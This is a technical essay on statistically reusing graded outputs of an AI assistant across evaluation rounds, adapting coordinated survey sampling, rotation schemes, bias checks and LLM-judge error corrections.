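Surveys of firms are very different. In the US government's survey of employers, most employment change within a year comes from continuing businesses, according to *Updating the BLS Current Employment Statistics Survey*. The net contribution of business births and deaths to monthly change is small and fairly stable.

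The estimate is not biased by the fact that retained outputs do not change, because the window's failure rate can change only when outputs enter or leave. Suppose a model update raises the assistant's failure rate from 10% to 16%, and the window then moves by 30 days, so that the new model wrote the latest third of the outputs in it. The window's failure rate rises from 10% to 12%.

With the coordinated samples, the standard error of this change is about 0.71 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 points. With independent samples, the standard error is about 1.14 points, and the interval includes zero. The evaluator can also compare the 500 fresh outputs directly with the 500 they replaced, which gives a difference of 6 points and an interval of about 1.8 to 10.2. This comparison uses the same evidence but measures the change in the model instead of the change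 in the window.

Two independent samples could give equally precise evidence if the evaluator compared only the outputs from the departing and arriving months, because the 60 days in between belong to both windows and cannot contribute to the true change. Coordination automatically removes the sampling noise from those 60 days, but its main advantage here is that the second round needs 1,000 fewer labels.

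Qualité and Tillé also consider estimating change from the shared units alone. They show that this is more precise than comparing the full samples if ρ is at least 1/(1 + r). With two thirds of the sample shared, the threshold is 0.6, which copied labels easily exceed. But an evaluator who followed this rule would always report a change of zero, because copied labels are identical in both rounds. The rule applies only if the population contains the same units in both rounds, which is untrue of a moving window. If the window has not moved and only the sample design has changed, zero is the right answer, and any difference between the two full-sample estimates is sampling error.

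Errors in copied labels can also create a false trend. Suppose the true failure rate is 10%, but graders miss a fifth of the failures and so report 8%. Better training then enables them to catch every failure in newly graded outputs. If the evaluator keeps copying the old labels, the reported rate will rise to 8.7%, 9.3% and finally 10% as new labels replace them over the next three draws. The assistant will appear to be getting worse, although only the grading has changed.

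Copying graded outputs into the new set shrinks the measured effects of a new model and of a change in grading by the same proportion, so it doesn't make the two easier to tell apart.

### Measuring precision in coordinated surveys

Statistical offices must do a harder calculation than the one above. Their strata can be small, firms move between strata, and the offices sometimes select a large share of the firms. The overlap is also random, because firms open and close between draws.

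Nordberg (1998), in *On variance estimation for measures of change when samples are coordinated*, developed a method for this problem at Statistics Sweden. It treats the observed sizes of the samples and their overlap as fixed, then groups firms by their old and new strata. Only firms that exist in both rounds contribute to the covariance, which measures how far the two estimates err in the same direction. Nordberg transforms the data for these firms so that ordinary survey software can calculate the result. The method calculates precision, but the paper does not measure how much coordination improves it.

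According to Wood's *On the Covariance Between Related Horvitz-Thompson Estimators*, Nordberg's later article (2000) averages such covariances over many simulated sample sizes. Wood instead derives an explicit formula that allows for births and deaths and is exact or nearly so for most of the rotation schemes that statistical offices use. Under this formula, units that leave the population affect precision even though they cannot be in both samples. If their values were unusually low, the covariance is higher and the estimate of change more precise; the reverse is true if their values were unusually high.

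Lindblom (2014) examined how the design of a Swedish survey of service-sector turnover affects how precisely it estimates change (*On Precision in Estimates of Change over Time*). The survey divides firms into strata by industry and size, and firms can change stratum between draws. If many do, the correlation between the samples falls, so Lindblom concludes that the design must anticipate such moves. For the assistant, the nearest equivalent is a new topic classifier when sampling rates differ between topics. If reclassification cut the shared outputs from 1,000 to 700, the standard error of the change would rise from 0.63 to about 0.80 points under the earlier assumptions.

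The simulations in *Coordination of spatially balanced samples* give more direct evidence of a benefit. With several selection methods, positive coordination reduced the variance of estimated differences compared with independent samples.

An evaluator who samples a tiny fraction of a large log can use a much simpler calculation. Let aᵢ be output i's share of the total weight in the old sample and bᵢ its share in the new one, with zero for a sample that does not contain it. For each distinct graded output, calculate

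dᵢ = bᵢ × (yᵢ − new rate) − aᵢ × (yᵢ − old rate)

The standard error of the change is approximately the square root of the sum of dᵢ². For the standard error of the average, the evaluator adds the two parts of each dᵢ instead of subtracting them, and halves the result. This calculation works for Poisson sampling with permanent random numbers because each output is selected independently of the others. If the sample includes a fixed number of outputs from each topic, the evaluator should subtract the topic's failure rate instead of the overall rate.

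In the example with equal weights, this gives the same 0.63 and 0.71 points. For household surveys with partly overlapping samples, Berger and Priam (2016) propose using a multivariate regression model to estimate the variance of a change.

### Composite estimators

So far, the estimate of the current failure rate has used only the labels in the new sample. A composite estimator also uses old answers from units that are no longer in it. Kolenikov and Angeles trace the study of repeated samples to Jessen, who in 1942 reported efficiency gains of 22% to 45% in an agricultural survey. They describe a simple version for two rounds:

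composite rate = (1 − α) × new rate + α × (new rate among shared units + old rate − old rate among shared units)

The part in the second bracket corrects for luck in which units the rounds share. If 10% of the whole old sample failed but only 9% of the shared units did, the shared units were unusually good. The estimator then adds one percentage point to their new rate. The number α controls how much influence this corrected figure has. Its best value is

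α = rρ / (2 × (1 − ρ × (1 − r)))

For copied labels, ρ is 1, so α is 1/2. The old and new rates among shared outputs are identical, so they cancel out and the estimate is the simple average of the two rounds' rates. If the population has not changed, this average has a standard error of 0.71 points in the running example, compared with 0.77 for the new sample alone. Giving all 2,000 distinct outputs equal weight would reduce the standard error slightly further, to 0.67.

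Jessen also derived the share of units, r, that a survey should measure again to best estimate the current level. The best share approximately satisfies r / (1 − r) = √(1 − ρ²), so it shrinks as the correlation ρ rises and reaches zero at ρ = 1, where paying for a second interview would be a waste because the answer is certain to be the same. The evaluator does not face this trade-off, because copying a label costs almost nothing.

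A moving window limits the composite estimator. After a 30-day move with steady traffic, all the old labels still in the window are already in the new sample. The other 500 old labels are for outputs that have left the window. If the evaluator included them after the model update described above, the estimate would be about 11% instead of the correct 12%.

Old labels outside the overlap are useful if their outputs are still in the window. This happens when traffic grows or when the evaluator gives a topic fewer places. Under Poisson sampling with permanent random numbers, output i has a label if its number was below pᵢ in the old draw or is below qᵢ in the new one. The chance of this is the larger of the two probabilities, so the evaluator can use every valid label in the window with

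weight of output i = 1 / max(pᵢ, qᵢ)

For births, pᵢ is zero, so the weight is 1/qᵢ as before. If the two draws were independent, the probability of having a label would instead be pᵢ + qᵢ − pᵢqᵢ.

In the example where traffic doubles to two million outputs, this formula uses the 500 valid labels that dropped out of the sample and gives the same result as the stratified method from knowledge graphs. At a 10% failure rate, the standard error falls from 0.77 to 0.71 percentage points. Unlike the stratified method, the formula also works when the sampling design changes.

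In *Get the Most out of Your Sample*, Cohen and Kaplan (2011) give a general reason for using the extra labels. They study samples of data that span several periods, such as traffic logs. They note that counting more of the sampling outcomes that reveal a value never increases the variance of an inverse-probability-weighted estimator and can reduce it. A copied label is a simple case, because an output's grade seen in either round is known for both.

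The gain can matter more for a single topic than for the total. In the earlier example of three topics, the first topic's sample shrank to 450 outputs and lost 100 graded outputs that were still in the window. Adding those 100 labels back reduces the standard error of that topic's failure rate from 1.41 to about 1.29 points.

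## Repeating the scheme: rotation, re-grading and checks for bias

Maximum overlap saves the most grading in the next round. But over many rounds, the same graded outputs influence one report after another, and developers have more time to learn from them. An evaluator who repeats the scheme needs to limit how long a label can be reused and check whether the retained units still resemble the rest.

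### How developers can affect the retained units

When developers read about a failure, they usually try to fix it. The fix doesn't change outputs already logged, so copied labels still describe them correctly. If the fix works for all users, later outputs fail less often, and the fresh units show the improvement.

Retained units can bias the results when a fix reaches them but not the rest of the population. Suppose developers train a new model on corrected answers to 1,000 old prompts, and an evaluator then runs it on those prompts and 500 new ones. If the model fails on 4% of the old prompts and 10% of the new ones, the measured failure rate is 6%, although users will see about 10%. All 1,500 answers need grading anyway, so keeping the old prompts saves little work, and the evaluator could draw new ones instead. Samples of users can become biased in the same way. If account managers take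 special care of the 300 users in the sample, those users' outputs are no longer typical.

Logged outputs are safer, but staff can still tamper with them. If a support team replaces 30 of the 100 failed answers among 1,000 retained outputs with passing ones, grading the current text will give a failure rate of 7% instead of 10%. Hashing the current text and comparing the result with the stored hashes reveals such edits.

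Developers may also use the graded set to make choices. Suppose they test 20 filters on the set's 150 failures, and each filter actually catches half of all failures. If the filters' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to catch about 58%. The labels are all correct, but the developers picked the filter that happened to suit these 150 cases. To measure how well it works, they need failures that played no part in the choice.

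### What repeated interviews do to survey answers

People sometimes answer differently because of earlier interviews, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. The US Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, interviews each household for four months, stops for eight and then interviews it for another four. Every month's sample therefore contains eight rotation groups at different stages, which should all give the same unemployment rate apart from sampling error.

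Krueger, Mas and Niu (2014), in *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias*, found that the measured unemployment rate varies with how long households have been in the survey. In the first half of 2014, it was 7.5% among households in their first month and 6.1% among those in their eighth, while the official rate was 6.5%. Part of the difference comes from households that stop responding. The bias jumped when the survey changed its questionnaire and interview methods in 1994, and they calculate that higher nonresponse can account for up to 45% of the jump. After the redesign, people who had already had several interviews also became less likely to say that they were looking for work.

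Repeated interviews do not always have this effect. The Canadian labour force survey showed no such bias, and the British one showed a modest and declining bias. In *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017) found convincing evidence of conditioning for at least some questions in the US survey. *Panel Conditioning in the U.S. Consumer Expenditure Survey* reports no decline in quality among 10,416 people who completed four interviews. Their later answers tended to be better, even though they had an incentive to hide purchases because each one they reported led to more questions.

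Grading doesn't change a logged output, but the people who build the assistant can learn from the grading. The size of this effect depends on what they see and how they use it, so an evaluator has to measure it on its own data.

### Evidence from reused test sets

In machine learning, the closest equivalent is adaptive overfitting, where developers who keep testing on the same items gradually favour whatever happens to work on them.

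Much of the evidence on reusing test sets is reassuring. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% on one and 11% to 14% on the other, which the researchers attributed to slightly harder images rather than overfitting. The models ranked in almost the same order, and each percentage point gained on the old set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If developers had merely been fitting the old set, their later gains should have shrunk on new images.

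Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure how much tuning on the test set inflates scores. In each run they tried 30 training configurations and chose the best one twice, once by its score on separate validation data and once by its score on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated scores by a statistically significant but usually small amount and barely changed model rankings. In 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in their main results, the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

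Detailed feedback is riskier. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models answers each prompt, then combining the rules that scored well. When the attacker saw only new record scores, the combined rule ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the attacker also saw the scores on each task for every rule that no earlier rule had beaten on all tasks. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

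They also prove how large a test set must be in the worst case to keep tracking the best score. The required size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions when the number of criteria is fixed, but with the square root when there are enough criteria. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten. A single monthly failure rate therefore gives developers little to overfit to, while separate rates for 20 topics give them much more.

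Training on the test items does the most damage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test in which base models kept writing after answering a benchmark question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval, with their reference solutions. Across 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item as wrong cut its average score from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. These reductions overstate the benefit of the detected leaks, because a model could have solved some of the items without having seen them.

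The same paper reports that two coding agents scored 13.3 and 15.8 points lower on modified versions of 89 familiar tasks. As with ImageNet, the cause of the drop is unclear, because the modified tasks may also be harder.

New items can still be contaminated, because a prompt that a user sent last week may repeat one that developers already trained on. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which describes a regularly refreshed benchmark, notes that recent publication alone does not establish that a test set is free of contamination.

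The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning the old one into a validation set after each round. An evaluator can do the same with outputs that leave the sample by giving developers those outputs and their grades, while sharing only summary figures for outputs still in use. The evaluator should share serious failures immediately, even if those outputs are still in use, and record which outputs developers have seen.

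### How statistical offices rotate their samples

Rotation replaces part of the sample in each round according to a plan. Statistical offices use it mainly to give firms a break from answering surveys, but it also limits how long any unit can influence the results.

Sweden's statistical office assigns every firm at random to one of five permanent rotation groups, as Ohlsson (1992) explains in *SAMU*. Each year the office shifts the random numbers of one group by 0.10. A firm whose inclusion probability is well below 0.10 therefore leaves the sample when its group is shifted, normally within five years. Shifting uniform random numbers by a constant and wrapping them around at the ends leaves them uniform, so the new sample is still a simple random sample.

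The office rejected a simpler method that shifts all the numbers a little every year. With an annual shift of 0.02, a firm with an inclusion probability of 0.10 would stay in the sample for five years, but a firm with a probability below 0.02 would stay for only one year.

Even with rotation groups, on average only about 15% of the smallest sampled firms left each year without being selected for another survey, compared with the planned 20%. Among firms with 20 to 49 employees, only 2% did. Many of these firms had high inclusion probabilities, so the shift often moved them from one sample into another. An evaluator who samples 0.15% of a log won't have this problem.

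Ohlsson describes unplanned rotation as a major problem of the Swedish system. Its allocation program often made slight changes to the number of firms sampled in each stratum, which moved firms in and out of the sample while hardly improving precision. The assistant's evaluator could cause the same problem by recalculating the ideal number of places for each topic every month. Each place moved between topics would require a new label for almost no benefit. Fixing the allocation for a year would require fewer new labels.

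Australia's statistical office guarantees firms a maximum time in the sample. Its selection intervals move only to the right, so a firm that has just left can't come straight back. McKenzie and Gross explain that the office divides each new sample into rotation groups by marking future starting points inside the interval. The interval's start reaches or passes one more mark each round, and after the last mark none of the original firms remain. Each stratum can have its own pace, so an evaluator could keep medical labels for three rounds and others for six. This takes more administration, because the office has to maintain a separate interval for every stratum.

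According to Matei and Smith, the Dutch system can remove the firms that have been in a survey longest. Copying this idea without adjustment would bias an evaluation set. In a 12-month window, a label more than six months old must belong to an output more than six months old, so discarding such labels and drawing replacements from the whole log would leave older outputs underrepresented. To avoid this, the replacements have to come from outputs of the same age as those removed.

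Switzerland's statistical office keeps a much fuller history of past selections. For each firm or person, its system divides the range from 0 to 1 into zones for different selection histories, as Qualité describes in *Developments on Coordinated Poisson Sampling*. A new survey selects a unit if the unit's random number falls in the zones that best fit the desired overlap with earlier surveys. For a panel with 20% annual rotation, the office draws five subsamples and replaces one each year, while updating the other four for births and deaths.

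Each selection can add a zone to a unit, so a unit can have 201 zones after 200 selections. Matei and Smith report that the system still worked well after 127 selections from about 600,000 businesses. For household surveys, which cover about 8.5 million people, it slowed and became unusable after about 200 selections, when the number of zones could have reached 1.7 billion. The office eventually restricted the household system to negative coordination. When a system combines positive and negative coordination, computing work grows at least with the square of the number of surveys. Switzerland has already had to reset its records.

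A rolling window largely avoids this problem, because an output in a 90-day window takes part in only three monthly draws. If the evaluator samples users instead, their selection histories can grow for years, so fixed random numbers with a simple rotation calendar are easier to maintain than a full record of past selections.

### A rotation rule for graded outputs

Suppose the assistant's evaluator uses a 12-month window, draws 1,500 outputs every month, and wants each label to serve in at most six draws. The Swedish method needs only small changes:

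1. Use a separate keyed hash of the identifier to place each output permanently in one of six groups.
2. Each month, subtract 0.10 from the random numbers of one group, taking the groups in turn. If a result is below zero, add 1.
3. Select the 1,500 outputs with the smallest numbers.

Selected outputs have numbers close to zero. When their group's turn comes, their numbers jump to about 0.90 and they leave the sample. Outputs in the same group whose numbers were just above 0.10 replace them. The replacements come from all parts of the window, so the sample keeps the right mix of ages. The shift must be larger than the highest inclusion probability. The shift of 0.10 is far above the 0.006 that the evaluator uses for medical outputs.

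With steady traffic, 11/12 of the old outputs are still in the window after a month, and 5/6 of those belong to groups that did not move. The evaluator keeps 1,500 × 11/12 × 5/6, or about 1,146 outputs, and buys 354 new labels. Over 12 draws, that comes to about 4,250 new labels.

A three-month window needs no extra rule, because its outputs expire after three draws. It requires 500 new labels a month, or 6,000 a year. The table compares these settings with two others.

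| Window | Rotation groups | Most draws per label | New labels per draw | New labels per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 3 | 500 | 6,000 |
| 12 months | None | 12 | 125 | 1,500 |
| 12 months | 6 | 6 | about 354 | 4,250 |
| 12 months | 3 | 3 | about 583 | 7,000 |

All four need far fewer labels than the 18,000 that independent monthly samples would need. But a long window is a poor choice when labels have a short life. The last row needs more labels than the three-month window, and its outputs are much older on average.

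The right limit on reuse depends on how people use the set. If developers see only a monthly failure rate, a label on a logged output can safely be reused until the output leaves a three-month window. A shorter limit makes sense if developers read the graded outputs and use them to choose between system versions.

### Re-grading and control samples

Rotation limits how long a problem can last, but it doesn't reveal one. To find outdated labels, the evaluator can mix a random selection of retained outputs, both passes and failures, into the queue of fresh ones. Graders should not know which outputs are old or see the earlier verdicts. Since the outputs haven't changed, any systematic difference between the old and new verdicts must come from the grading, such as graders becoming stricter. The comparison doesn't show which standard is right, so an expert may have to decide.

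Comparing two verdicts on the same output is efficient. If today's graders reverse 6% of old verdicts, re-grading 300 outputs gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points for the change in the failure rate. Re-grading that many twice a year adds 600 gradings to the 6,000 that the three-month window already needs.

Re-grading can't show whether the retained outputs are typical. The key is kept secret because someone who knew the random numbers could send the selected requests to a stronger model. If that had happened, graders would confirm that those answers were good. To detect this, evaluators need a control sample of ungraded outputs from the same period as the retained ones, drawn with a different key.

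Survey statisticians use the same idea for people who drop out of long studies. A large US study of family incomes that began in 1968 had lost nearly half of its original members by 1989. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (Deng, Hillygus and colleagues, 2013) explains that researchers can't tell from the remaining members' answers whether the losses cause bias, but they can with a refreshment sample, a group of new, randomly chosen people who receive the same questionnaire at the same time as the old members. *A Test Based on Panel Refreshments for Panel Conditioning* (Van Landeghem, 2014) uses such newcomers to test whether a trend in people's answers is genuine or comes from how the study measures it.

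Deng and colleagues point out that a rotating panel provides the equivalent of a refreshment sample, since each new group is a random sample of the same population. The 12-month rule with six groups has this advantage. Of its 354 fresh outputs each month, about 125 are births and 229 come from the same 11 months as the retained ones. The evaluator can use those 229 as a control sample without any extra grading. With the three-month window, every fresh output is a birth, so the evaluator has to grade a separate control sample.

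With a log of a million outputs, a control sample of 300 will share about 0.45 outputs with the main sample on average, but the two could overlap considerably in a small group, such as a rare language. Negative coordination prevents this. Matei, Smith and colleagues describe one such rule in *Targetted double control of burden in multiple surveys*. An output enters the main sample if uᵢ is below its inclusion probability for that sample, and it enters the control sample if 1 − uᵢ is below its inclusion probability for the control sample. No output can enter both if its two probabilities add up to no more than 1. The method reuses the main sample's random numbers, so it is a weaker check if those numbers may have leaked.

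### When retained and fresh units disagree

The cheapest check uses labels that the evaluator already has. Suppose graders failed 10% of the 1,000 retained outputs and 14% of the 500 fresh ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

The 4-point difference is therefore about 2.2 standard errors. If the two groups had the same underlying failure rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. An evaluator who runs the test every month and investigates any gap above 1.96 standard errors should expect about one false alarm every 20 months.

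A real gap between the 10% failure rate for retained outputs and the 14% rate for fresh ones could still have several causes. Earlier graders may have been more lenient, in which case the retained outputs would also fail 14% of the time under today's standard. The traffic may have changed, since in a three-month window all the retained outputs come from the first two months and all the fresh ones from the third. Or the retained outputs may be unusually good for their period because someone interfered with them. Each of these would produce the same two failure rates, but the other checks would give different results for each.

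| Explanation | Retained outputs, old labels | Retained outputs, re-graded | Control outputs from the same two months | Fresh outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated labels | 10% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Changed traffic | 10% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Untypical retained outputs | 10% | 10% | 14% | 14% |

Blind re-grading separates outdated labels from changed traffic because it changes the graders while keeping the outputs the same. With 300 re-graded outputs and a standard error of 1.4 points, the evaluator has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point change in grading standards. A control sample would need more than 1,100 outputs to be as precise, because its outputs differ from the retained ones.

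If several causes are at work, the same figures divide the gap between them. Let R be the failure rate among re-graded outputs and C the rate in the control sample. Then

fresh rate − old retained rate = (R − old retained rate) + (C − R) + (fresh rate − C)

The terms on the right measure the effects of outdated labels, atypical retained outputs and changed traffic, in that order. If R and C are both 12%, outdated labels and changed traffic account for 2 points each. Each term has its own sampling error, so a small term may be only noise.

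The right response depends on the cause. If traffic has changed, the retained labels are still valid, and the combined failure rate of 11.3% is a fair estimate for the whole window. If the labels are outdated, that figure mixes two standards, and the evaluator should either re-grade the remaining retained outputs or adjust their old failure rate by the change found in those already re-graded. If the retained outputs are atypical, re-grading won't help, and the evaluator has to replace them with a new random sample, drawn with a new key.

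## Choosing between coordination and other uses of old labels

Coordination cannot reuse any labels when the old and new windows don't overlap, and it doesn't help with a new model's answers. Several methods can still use the information in the old labels without placing the old outputs in the new set.

A coordinated sample is representative because of how the evaluator drew it, even if failure rates have since changed. Most other uses of old labels need the extra assumption that something has stayed the same, such as the failure rate on each kind of request, the errors of an LLM judge, or the accuracy of the human labellers.

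### Reweighting old labels to match new traffic

Suppose the assistant's requests fall into three topics, which made up 40%, 40% and 20% of traffic when the evaluator drew the old sample. They now make up 30%, 40% and 30%. Reweighting, also called importance weighting, gives each old label the weight

weight = topic's share of new traffic / topic's share of old traffic

| Topic | Old labels | Failure rate | Weight | Labels after weighting |
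|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 600 | 2% | 0.75 | 450 |
| Second | 600 | 4% | 1 | 600 |
| Third | 300 | 8% | 1.5 | 450 |

The old failure rate was 4%. With the new weights it is 4.6%, and the evaluator has not bought a single label.

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. Survey statisticians measure the loss with Kish's effective sample size, which Dobi and colleagues also display on Pinterest's dashboards:

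effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here it is 1,500² / (600 × 0.75² + 600 × 1² + 300 × 1.5²), so the 1,500 old labels are worth about 1,395 new ones. This formula assumes that grades vary equally within every topic. In the example, the topic with the most failures gets the extra weight, and the exact variance gives about 1,240 instead.

The effective sample size can also be high even when the estimate is imprecise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, a deteriorating risk score made the confidence interval 63% wider because the sample contained fewer violations, but the effective sample size hardly changed. An evaluator should track the number of graded failures as well.

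Reweighting assumes that the failure rate within each topic has not changed. If a model update doubled the rate in all three topics, the true overall rate would be 9.2%, but the reweighted estimate would still be 4.6%. A small random sample of new outputs can test this assumption, though not very sensitively. With 300 new labels, the failure rate in the sample would have to differ from the reweighted estimate by about 2.6 percentage points to be statistically significant.

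Reweighting old labels can't account for new kinds of traffic. Suppose users start sending the assistant scanned forms, which make up 10% of requests and fail 20% of the time. The old sample contains no such requests, so it has no labels for them to reweight. Reweighting gives an estimate of 4.6% for the other 90% of traffic, while the true overall failure rate is 6.1%. Without labels for the scanned forms, the evaluator knows only that the overall rate is between 4.1% and 14.1%.

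A few old labels from the new kind of traffic barely help. If 3 of the 1,500 old outputs were scanned forms, each would get a weight of 50 and the effective sample size would fall to about 258. A coordinated sample includes new kinds of traffic automatically, because every new output has a chance of selection.

The choice of topics can also bias the result if the evaluator tries several groupings and keeps the one with the best failure rate. *CS-WCP* (2026), which deals with LLM judges when traffic proportions change, requires the evaluator either to fix the groups before anyone sees the test labels or to derive them from separate, unlabelled data.

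### When more than the mix has changed

Reweighting can make an estimate worse if the recorded features change for a reason other than user behaviour. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. They compared their estimates of the model's F1 score, a measure of classification performance from 0 to 1, with the true score.

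| What changed | Error if the old score is kept | Error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| A database fault recorded active users as inactive | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Reweighting worked almost perfectly when users really became less active, but after the database fault it treated active users as if they were about to leave.

A new topic classifier could cause the same mistake for the assistant. If the old classifier assigned topics to the old graded outputs and the new one assigned topics to the new traffic, the mix may appear to move from 40, 40, 20 to 30, 40, 30 even though users are asking the same questions. Running one classifier on both sets of outputs prevents this.

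Leest and colleagues propose reproducing any known fault in the old labelled data and then reweighting by features that the fault did not affect. In tests with simulated faults, this generally gave the smallest errors. But in a 12-week illustration, the method missed a sharp fall in performance when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. It could not reproduce the underlying cause because nobody had identified it.

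Another complication is that people may have chosen which old outputs to grade. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine this problem of selective labelling with a change in the population. For the assistant, their weighting formula amounts to

weight = (new share / old share) × (1 / chance that an old output of this kind was graded)

Suppose reviewers graded 1 in 100 outputs that users had flagged and 1 in 1,000 of the others, and flagged outputs then rose from 5% to 10% of traffic. To represent the new traffic, each graded output gets a weight of 200 if it was flagged (100 × 10/5) and about 947 if it was not (1,000 × 90/95). This calculation requires each output's chance of being graded, which the evaluator knows for a probability sample but has to estimate from recorded features for a collection of graded complaints.

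Ulichney and Coston tested their approach on records of intensive-care patients, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the true error. They trained a model on one hospital's patients and estimated its error at three hospitals with different populations. Their preferred estimator also predicts the error from patients' features and uses the weighted labels to correct that prediction. It had the least bias at all three hospitals, while methods that corrected for only one of the two problems could be misleading.

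All the methods became increasingly biased when an unrecorded factor affected both the outcome and the chance of being labelled. This is likely for many graded complaints, since a reviewer who opens an output because something looks wrong is reacting to a factor that the log doesn't record. Reweighting may make some labels with unknown inclusion probabilities usable, but not labels selected in this way.

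### Correcting an LLM judge with old human labels

An LLM judge can grade far more outputs than people can, but it makes mistakes. Old human labels show how many. Suppose the judge grades the assistant's 1,500 human-graded outputs, with these results:

| | Judge says fail | Judge says pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human says fail | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Human says pass | 42 | 1,398 | 1,440 |

The judge fails 90 outputs, or 6%, while the human failure rate is 4%. It is therefore 2 percentage points too harsh on average. Prediction-powered inference subtracts this error from the judge's failure rate on new outputs:

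estimated failure rate = judge's rate on new outputs − (judge's rate on old outputs − human rate on old outputs)

If the judge then grades 100,000 new outputs and fails 6.5% of them, the estimate is 4.5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimator is unbiased when the human-graded outputs and the new ones come from the same population.

Old labels may not meet that condition. Even if the judge recognises failures as well as before, its average error depends on the failure rate. In the example, it catches 80% of failures and wrongly fails 2.9% of good outputs. If the true failure rate rises to 10%, the judge will fail 10.6% of outputs. Subtracting 2 points gives 8.6%, which is too low.

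The Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests, avoids this problem by using the two error rates separately:

estimated failure rate = (judge's rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The result is (0.106 − 0.029) / (0.80 − 0.029), or 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this estimator remains valid after a change in traffic if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this claim by varying the proportion of correct answers in the human-graded set and also found the estimator robust.

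However, it can be less precise. Here its standard error is about 0.86 percentage points, compared with 0.77 for 1,500 new human labels. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which is estimated from only 60 old failures. Lee and colleagues suggest grading a small pilot set first, then using the results to decide how many correct and incorrect answers to add.

### When the judge's errors change

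Neither correction works if the judge's error rates change. Suppose a new model's failures are subtler, so the judge catches 60% of them instead of 80%. With a true failure rate of 10%, the judge marks 8.6% of outputs as failures. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels gives 6.6%, and the Rogan-Gladen estimator gives 7.4%. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval without reducing the bias.

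Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the error that results when evaluators use one set of human labels to correct a judge for several models. The size of the error depends on Youden's J, which is the judge's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. The correction divides by J, so any mismatch in the judge's error rates has a much larger effect when J is small.

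In one test, Mistral Large judged biology answers from two models, and its J was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. On these questions, applying the same correction to both models could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler therefore recommends checking J separately for each model, which requires some human labels for each.

Replacing the judge is easier to deal with. The old outputs and human verdicts have not changed, so the evaluator can run the new judge on the same 1,500 outputs and calculate its error rates without new human grading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing a new judge on such a fixed set before using it. If the new judge cannot tell good answers from bad ones, the evaluator should withhold its scores. If it ranks answers differently from the old judge, the answers need rescoring. Recalibration can fix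 only a uniform shift in scores.

A judge that works on one task may fail on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examined 448 cases of reusing a judge's calibration in a different subject area, across eight judges and eight areas. A judge can keep ranking answers correctly while the probabilities it reports become unusable. The paper's statistical test can reject a reused calibration, but passing the test does not prove the calibration is sound.

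*Causal Judge Evaluation* likewise checks whether a calibration transfers before applying it. Its reference labels cost about 16 times as much as the judge's scores, which creates a strong incentive to skip such checks.

Coordination can also supply labels for the other methods. In the 30-day move, the coordinated sample contains 1,000 retained outputs and 500 fresh ones, all with human labels. If the judge makes different errors on the two groups, old labels alone are probably no longer enough. The full set is also a random sample of the current window, so prediction-powered inference is valid even if the judge's errors have changed over time.

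A refined version called PPI++ makes better use of this sample:

estimated failure rate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in window − judge's rate in sample)

The evaluator chooses the λ that minimises the variance, which is about 0.52 for the judge in the example. If the judge grades 100,000 random outputs from the window, the standard error at a 4% failure rate falls from 0.51 to 0.39 percentage points, about what 2,500 human labels would give without the judge, instead of the 1,500 used. With the simpler estimator, λ = 1, it would fall only to 0.49. The evaluator must not tune the judge's instructions on the same 1,500 outputs, or the judge will look more accurate in the sample than it is elsewhere.

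### Carrying over labellers' reliability

HERO, a general evaluation method that Ruan and colleagues tested on 3D-object data, reuses each labeller's estimated reliability instead of individual labels. It needs ordinary labels for the new outputs but no new expert labels.

HERO first uses past expert labels to estimate how often each labeller catches a defect and how often they pass a good object. It also uses past objects that no expert graded, by estimating how likely each was to be defective. It then finds the overall defect rate that best explains the labellers' new verdicts.

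A reliable labeller's verdict has more influence than an unreliable one's, whereas a majority vote would count them equally. Suppose one labeller fails 80% of defective objects and 5% of good ones. A "fail" from this person is 16 times as likely for a defective object as for a good one. For a labeller who fails 50% of defective objects and 40% of good ones, the ratio is only 1.25.

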